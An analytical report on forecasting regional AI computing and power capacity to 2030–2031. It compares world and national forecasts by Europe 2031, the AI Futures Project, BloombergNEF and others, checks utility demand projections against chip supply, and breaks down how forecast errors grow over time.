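The last row covers the Gulf, India, Southeast Asia and all remaining countries. Dividing its 3.2 million H100e among them would require further assumptions, and the remainder may also include chips in warehouses or in transit. For a country such as Malaysia or the UAE, the capacity of sites known to be operating is a better starting point. That capacity is a minimum, and server imports minus re-exports can show whether the true figure is likely to be much higher.

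## Projecting regional capacity to 2030

To estimate a region's future AI capacity, forecasters start with the world's current capacity, apply an assumed growth rate, and assign the region a share of the result. They then check the projected world total against what chip factories could make.

regional capacity = present world stock × growth factor for each year × regional share

Forecasts published since 2025 put world AI capacity in 2030 between 200 GW and 435 GW. For a region such as Europe, uncertainty one year ahead comes mostly from its share of world capacity, but by five years ahead the growth rate accounts for most of it.

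### From 30 GW to 373 GW

Europe 2031 starts from about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and projects 373 GW by 2031, with growth slowing from 2.2-fold a year to 1.25-fold. It does not list the yearly factors in its text, but these would fit:

30 GW × 2.2 × 1.9 × 1.65 × 1.45 × 1.24 ≈ 372 GW

Growth averages 66% a year if "by 2031" means the start of that year, as assumed here, and 52% if it means the end.

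Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, set the supply limit. Europe 2031 projects about 700 of them by 2031. If they made only AI chips from 2026, they could produce enough for 780–870 GW. Europe 2031 assumes that half of this capacity goes to AI, which gives 390–430 GW, and concludes that 373 GW is feasible.

This limit leaves less room than the comparison suggests. Adding 343 GW to the existing 30 GW would take 39–44% of everything the EUV machines could make. In 2025, the chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD used about 10% of the most advanced processor wafers. AI's share would therefore have to average roughly four times its recent level, although the two percentages are not strictly comparable because memory makers also use EUV machines. Replacing worn-out chips would take more capacity. If owners had scrapped every chip sold before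 2026, factories would have to produce the full 373 GW, or 87–96% of the capacity that Europe 2031 assumes for AI.

### Older forecasts and the capacity built since

Europe 2031 based its total on work by the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The group published its projections in April 2025 in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), so two of the projected years can be compared with later estimates.

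| End of year | Computing, forecast | Computing, later estimate | Power, forecast | Power, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million H100e | 15 GW | 30 GW |
| 2026 | 40 million H100e | 52 million H100e | 29 GW | 65 GW |
| 2027 | 100 million H100e | | 62 GW | |

The later estimates for 2026 are themselves extrapolated from sales. Even so, the forecast was nearly right about computing in 2025 but underestimated power by a factor of two, an error that could mislead a grid planner. Dean assumed that each H100e would need 750 W in 2025, including cooling, but 30 GW for 20 million H100e is 1,500 W each. Even a site full of B200s needs about 1,160 W per H100e.

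The AI Futures Project's figure of 435 GW for 2030, from a spreadsheet that accompanied this work, is hard to reconcile with the written reasoning. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production to about 25% a year after 2027. The forecast adds 33 GW in 2027. If additions then grew by 25% a year, the total in 2030 would be 219 GW. If power per new chip also rose by 10% a year, the total would be 256 GW. Reaching 435 GW would require additions to grow by more than 80% a year.

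According to an earlier draft by Europe 2031, the group later cut the figure to about 300 GW. The draft extended that number by a year to get 373 GW. The final version omits the 300 GW figure, so it is second-hand. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), appeared in July 2026. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, so any computing totals in it would describe what the group wants to happen.

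The cut from 435 GW to 300 GW was larger than it looks, because the starting stock had doubled from 15 GW to 30 GW. Projected growth fell from 29-fold in five years to tenfold.

The best-known forecast for the United States published in 2025 is by EPRI and Epoch AI. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* summarised it as about 5 GW of AI capacity at the time and more than 50 GW by 2030. The study itself focused on single training runs, and Epoch AI expected the largest to draw 4–16 GW in 2030.

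The United States will probably pass 50 GW years before 2030. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 would need around 65 GW, which means 33 GW in the United States if it has half of them and 43 GW if it has two-thirds. Some of those chips are not running yet, but another year of growth near the recent pace would take the country past 50 GW in 2027 or soon after. The projection's low starting stock explains much of the error, since the same tenfold growth from the 9.2 GW that Xie and colleagues found for 2024 would give 92 GW.

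Other forecasters start from demand or construction plans. The consultancy Bain projected in its *Technology Report* that the world would need 200 GW for computing by 2030, half of it in the United States. In *Six things to know about BNEF's new US data center capacity outlook* (2026), the energy research firm BloombergNEF forecast 118 GW of American data centres of all kinds in 2030, 52% more than it had expected seven months earlier. It raised the forecast mainly because developers had announced another 101 GW of projects.

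| Forecast | Made in | What it covers | Capacity | Main anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, spreadsheet | 2025 | World AI | 435 GW in 2030 | Chip production |
| AI Futures Project, in Europe 2031 draft | 2026 | World AI | 300 GW in 2030 | Chip production |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | World AI | 373 GW by 2031 | Chip production |
| Bain | 2025 | World computing | 200 GW in 2030 | Demand for computing |
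| EPRI and Epoch AI | 2025 | US AI | Over 50 GW in 2030 | Power for training |
| BloombergNEF | 2026 | All US data centres | 118 GW in 2030 | Announced projects |

The IEA is more cautious than any of the world forecasts in the table. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, it projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple, and argues that bottlenecks make faster near-term growth less likely. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reported in November that the IEA expected a doubling by the end of the decade. Doubling 65 GW would give 130 GW, less than half the AI Futures Project's lower figure.

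Current construction supports the higher forecasts, at least for 2027. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add 50 GW of data centres that year. It identifies 40 campuses, with more than 24 GW due in 2027, where construction was well advanced and most sites already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. An investor quoted in the report expected only about 25 GW in total, which those 40 campuses would nearly reach by themselves if the photographs have been interpreted correctly. The report's total covers more than AI, and its authors sell the underlying data, but an estimate based on buildings under construction is much better evidence than one based on announcements.

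### Whether national shares will persist

The simplest way to divide a world total is to assume that today's shares continue. Dean did this for China, holding its share at around 12% through 2027. In the later AI Futures figures, as given in Europe 2031's draft, the United States' share falls only from 87% in 2026 to 84% by 2030, while China's rises from 11% to 16%. This leaves 2% for everyone else in 2026 and almost nothing by 2030.

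That 2% is too low already, since sovereign AI projects alone bought roughly a tenth of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. Europe 2031 rejected this part of the forecast and set shares partly from announced projects:

| Region | Share in 2031 | Capacity | How Europe 2031 set the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Just over 5% | 21 GW | Existing and announced sites |
| China | 15% | 56 GW | AI Futures Project's forecast |
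| Rest of the world | 11% | 41 GW | Judgement, with announced projects as support |
| United States | Just under 70% | 255 GW | Remainder |

These shares mix two ways of counting. China's starting share is based on who owns the chips, while Europe's is based on where they are. The American figure is what remains after subtracting the other three rows, so it includes every chip they miss, including smuggled chips in China and American-owned chips at unlisted foreign sites.

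The forecast also treats announcements unequally across regions. Its European total assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced. The rest of the world's 11% share of 373 GW is 41 GW, but the gigawatt-scale projects that the forecast lists there, in six countries, total almost 24 GW. Smaller projects in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan would have to supply the other 17 GW, even if companies cancelled none of the large ones.

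A single country can change a regional forecast. Europe 2031 raised its projected European total for 2031 from about 17.5 GW in the draft to 21 GW in the final version. France accounts for the whole increase, as its share rose from 24% (4.2 GW) to 37% (7.8 GW). SoftBank's pledge of a 5 GW network there may be the reason.

By changing trade rules, governments can shift a country's share of global AI capacity faster than new construction can. If China admitted the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, they would need about 1.2 GW, over a third of the 3.45 GW that Europe 2031's figures imply for all of China at the start of 2026. The American licence rule of November 2026 covers Brazil and Malaysia, which account for part of the growth that Europe 2031 projects for the rest of the world. The rule's exception for American companies could favour American owners over local ones in both countries.

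To reach 56 GW, China would have to add about 52 GW in five years. Its known new supply for 2026, from Huawei, Cambricon and licensed H200 sales, is about 1.07 million H100e. That hardware needs 2.2–3.7 GW, depending on its efficiency, so annual additions would have to grow by 55–85% a year. Huawei's output of computing power is growing by about two-thirds in 2026, which is within that range, but a third of its chips that year use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. A 15% share is therefore possible only if Chinese memory makers expand quickly, Huawei's designs keep avoiding high-bandwidth memory, or imports resume.

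In late 2024, IFP expected the world's AI data centres to need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030, while forecasts had American generation growing by only 30 GW. It concluded that most new AI capacity would have to go abroad if these trends continued. Estimates that the United States still has around two-thirds of the global total suggest that this has not happened so far. IFP had recommended generating power on site to get around grid limits, and American developers have done so at Abilene and elsewhere.

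The American lead in construction speed is less secure. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the return on a 100 MW data centre in ten countries and ranked the United States second, after the United Arab Emirates. A one-year delay would push it down to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. The delay would cost about $550 million, which is only 5.5% of the project's lifetime value. Because the ranking is so close, a drop of three places may not shift much investment, especially when American companies already have land, staff and customers at home.

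A new American site takes about two years from approval to first operation, so most of the capacity that will open by 2028 is already under construction or close to it. Among the largest planned sites listed in Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*, Meta's Hyperion, the Amazon and Anthropic campus at New Carlisle, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should have a combined 5.9 GW by May 2028. That is almost three times the capacity that Europe 2031 projects for all of Europe at the end of 2026. The contrast is exaggerated because American sites are easier to find, but the assumption that regional shares will persist is much safer to 2028 than to 2031.

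Regional projections also depend on whether chips or electricity will be scarcer. Gartner expects access to power to be the limit by 2030, according to Amir (2026) in *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think the shortage could move to memory and processors in 2027–28. If chips are scarce, a region that builds faster takes them from other regions, and the world total stays the same. Europe 2031 assumes this in its alternative scenario, where Europe's share reaches 15% and the American share falls by about nine percentage points. If power is scarce, chips sit unused until there are powered buildings to put them in, so a new European grid connection adds to the world total without reducing American capacity.

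### Testing American power forecasts against chip supply

Forecasts based on electricity and forecasts based on chips should agree, because every AI data centre needs both. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) used this to test American utilities' demand projections. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, commissioned the study. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, noted that the group had voiced concerns about data centres' environmental effects.

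The consultancy added up forecasts from utilities, grid operators and state agencies covering 77% of the American power sector, using the low case where a forecaster offered several. In total, the forecasts showed data-centre demand growing by 57 GW from 2025 to 2030. Each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, would need about 1,500 W in 2025 and 1,750 W in 2030. The forecasts therefore implied an average of 5.8 million new chips a year.

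On the supply side, the study started from 3.85 million data-centre chips in 2023, almost all from Nvidia. It raised this by 19% in 2024, 11% in 2025, 10% a year to 2028 and 7.6% a year after that, which gives 7.9 million chips in 2030. Six years of output would support 63 GW:

57 GW ÷ 63 GW ≈ 90%

The United States would need 90% of the world's new chips, although it accounted for less than half of world demand. The study concluded that developers could not build everything in the forecasts.

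The study's arithmetic is correct, but its supply assumption proved too low within months. It assumed that chips would stay about the size of an H100, and its growth rates give 5.1 million of them for 2025. Excluding sales to China, Nvidia alone had shipped six million Blackwell dies by October 2025, each about as large as an H100's. Each die also draws about as much power as the study assumed per chip, so the error is in the number of chips.

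The growth rates came from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry or large parts of it. AI chips used only a small part of the industry's advanced wafers, so their production could grow many times faster than the industry by taking wafers from other products. The study's 11% growth for 2025 was far too low. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* gives a 2.7-fold rise in new computing power for that year, though better designs explain part of it. In 2025 and 2026 together, the world bought AI chips that need roughly 50 GW, about four-fifths of what the study projected for six years.

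The same test gives a very different result with the AI Futures Project's lower forecast. If world capacity grows from about 15 GW at the end of 2024 to 300 GW in 2030, the American forecasts require 20% of the 285 GW added. Those forecasts cover 77% of the power sector, and scaling them up to the whole country raises the share to 26%. Under this lower forecast, chip supply gives no reason to think the utilities' national total was too high.

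The study also presents evidence that does not depend on chips. Developers submit duplicate requests, which inflate the forecasts, and many requests had no signed contract. Utilities that own power plants also earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have little reason to doubt a large customer. If that customer never arrives, households and other businesses may have to pay for the unused plant. These points apply best to a single utility, whose forecast can be far too high even when the national total is too low.

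Utilities have reason to plan early, because if they underestimate demand, customers have to wait and may go elsewhere. The study acknowledges this, as well as the fact that utilities discount uncertain requests and some require financial commitments from developers. Later forecasts mostly moved toward the utilities' projections. Carter, King and colleagues (2026), in *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, examined a case in which American demand grows 30% faster through 2030 than in their outlook from the year before.

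The two anchors now disagree in the opposite direction. A 70% American share of 300 GW would be 210 GW of AI capacity in 2030, but BloombergNEF expects only 118 GW for all American data centres. If that figure covers only IT power, adding cooling and losses raises it to 142–165 GW, still below 210 GW. About 18 GW of American capacity currently serves ordinary computing. Subtracting this from BloombergNEF's total leaves around 100 GW for AI, or a third of the world's 300 GW.

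At least one of the world total, the American share and the power forecast must therefore be wrong. BloombergNEF may well raise its forecast again, but it would have to nearly double the figure to match the other two. A forecaster who combines a high chip-based total with a constant American share should explain where the additional 110 GW or so of American data centres would get power.

### How errors grow with time

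On a total of 373 GW, a European share of 5% means 19 GW and a share of 8% means 30 GW. Europe 2031 uses both percentages, for different years. Adding an error of 25% in the world total widens the range to between 14 and 37 GW:

| World total | Europe at 5% | Europe at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 280 GW | 14 GW | 22 GW |
| 373 GW | 19 GW | 30 GW |
| 466 GW | 23 GW | 37 GW |

An error in the growth rate compounds. If the assumed growth factor of 1.66 a year is 10% too low and the true factor is 1.82, the total after five years is 601 GW. If the assumed factor is 10% too high, the total is 220 GW. An error of this size is realistic. From a starting point of 30 GW, reaching Bain's 200 GW in 2030 requires growth of 46% a year and reaching Dean's 435 GW requires 71%, so the two growth factors differ by 17%.

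To compare the sources of error, suppose that the starting stock is uncertain by a factor of 1.2, the growth factor by 1.1 in each year, and Europe's share by 1.26, which is the distance from the middle of the 5–8% range to either end. Treat each as one standard error and assume that the three are independent. For errors expressed as factors, the logarithms combine like this, where *t* is the number of years:

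(log of total error)² = (log 1.2)² + (*t* × log 1.1)² + (log 1.26)²

| Source of error | Part of the variance after one year | Part after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | 34% | 11% |
| Growth rate | 9% | 72% |
| European share | 57% | 17% |
| **Total error** | **Factor of 1.37** | **Factor of 1.75** |

After one year, uncertainty in the regional share is the largest source of error, and uncertainty in the growth rate adds very little. The growth rate becomes the larger source midway through the third year. After five years, the central estimate for Europe is 24 GW, with a range of 13 to 41 GW, and the true value would fall outside that range about a third of the time. For the United States, where the share has a smaller percentage error, growth becomes the largest source of error by the end of the second year.

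The result depends on the growth error being the same every year, which is reasonable if the cause is lasting, such as a shortage of EUV machines. If the errors were independent from year to year, they would partly cancel, and the total error after five years would be a factor of only 1.44. The European share would then still be the largest source of error.

Europe 2031 added up European sites to get 21 GW, then divided by its world total of 373 GW to get Europe's share. If companies built those sites but the world total was only 300 GW, Europe would still have 21 GW, and its share would be 7%. Multiplying 300 GW by the original share would wrongly give 17 GW.

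Actual forecasts have missed by more than these factors. Dean's power figure for the end of 2026 was too low by a factor of 2.2 after 20 months. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF raised its forecast for American data centres in 2035 about 2.5-fold in 15 months, from roughly 78 GW to 194 GW. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, one of the few older forecasts to publish a range, gave 20 million to 400 million H100e for training by 2030. A range that wide is of little use for sizing a substation, but it reflects the past errors of these forecasts better than a single figure such as 373 GW.
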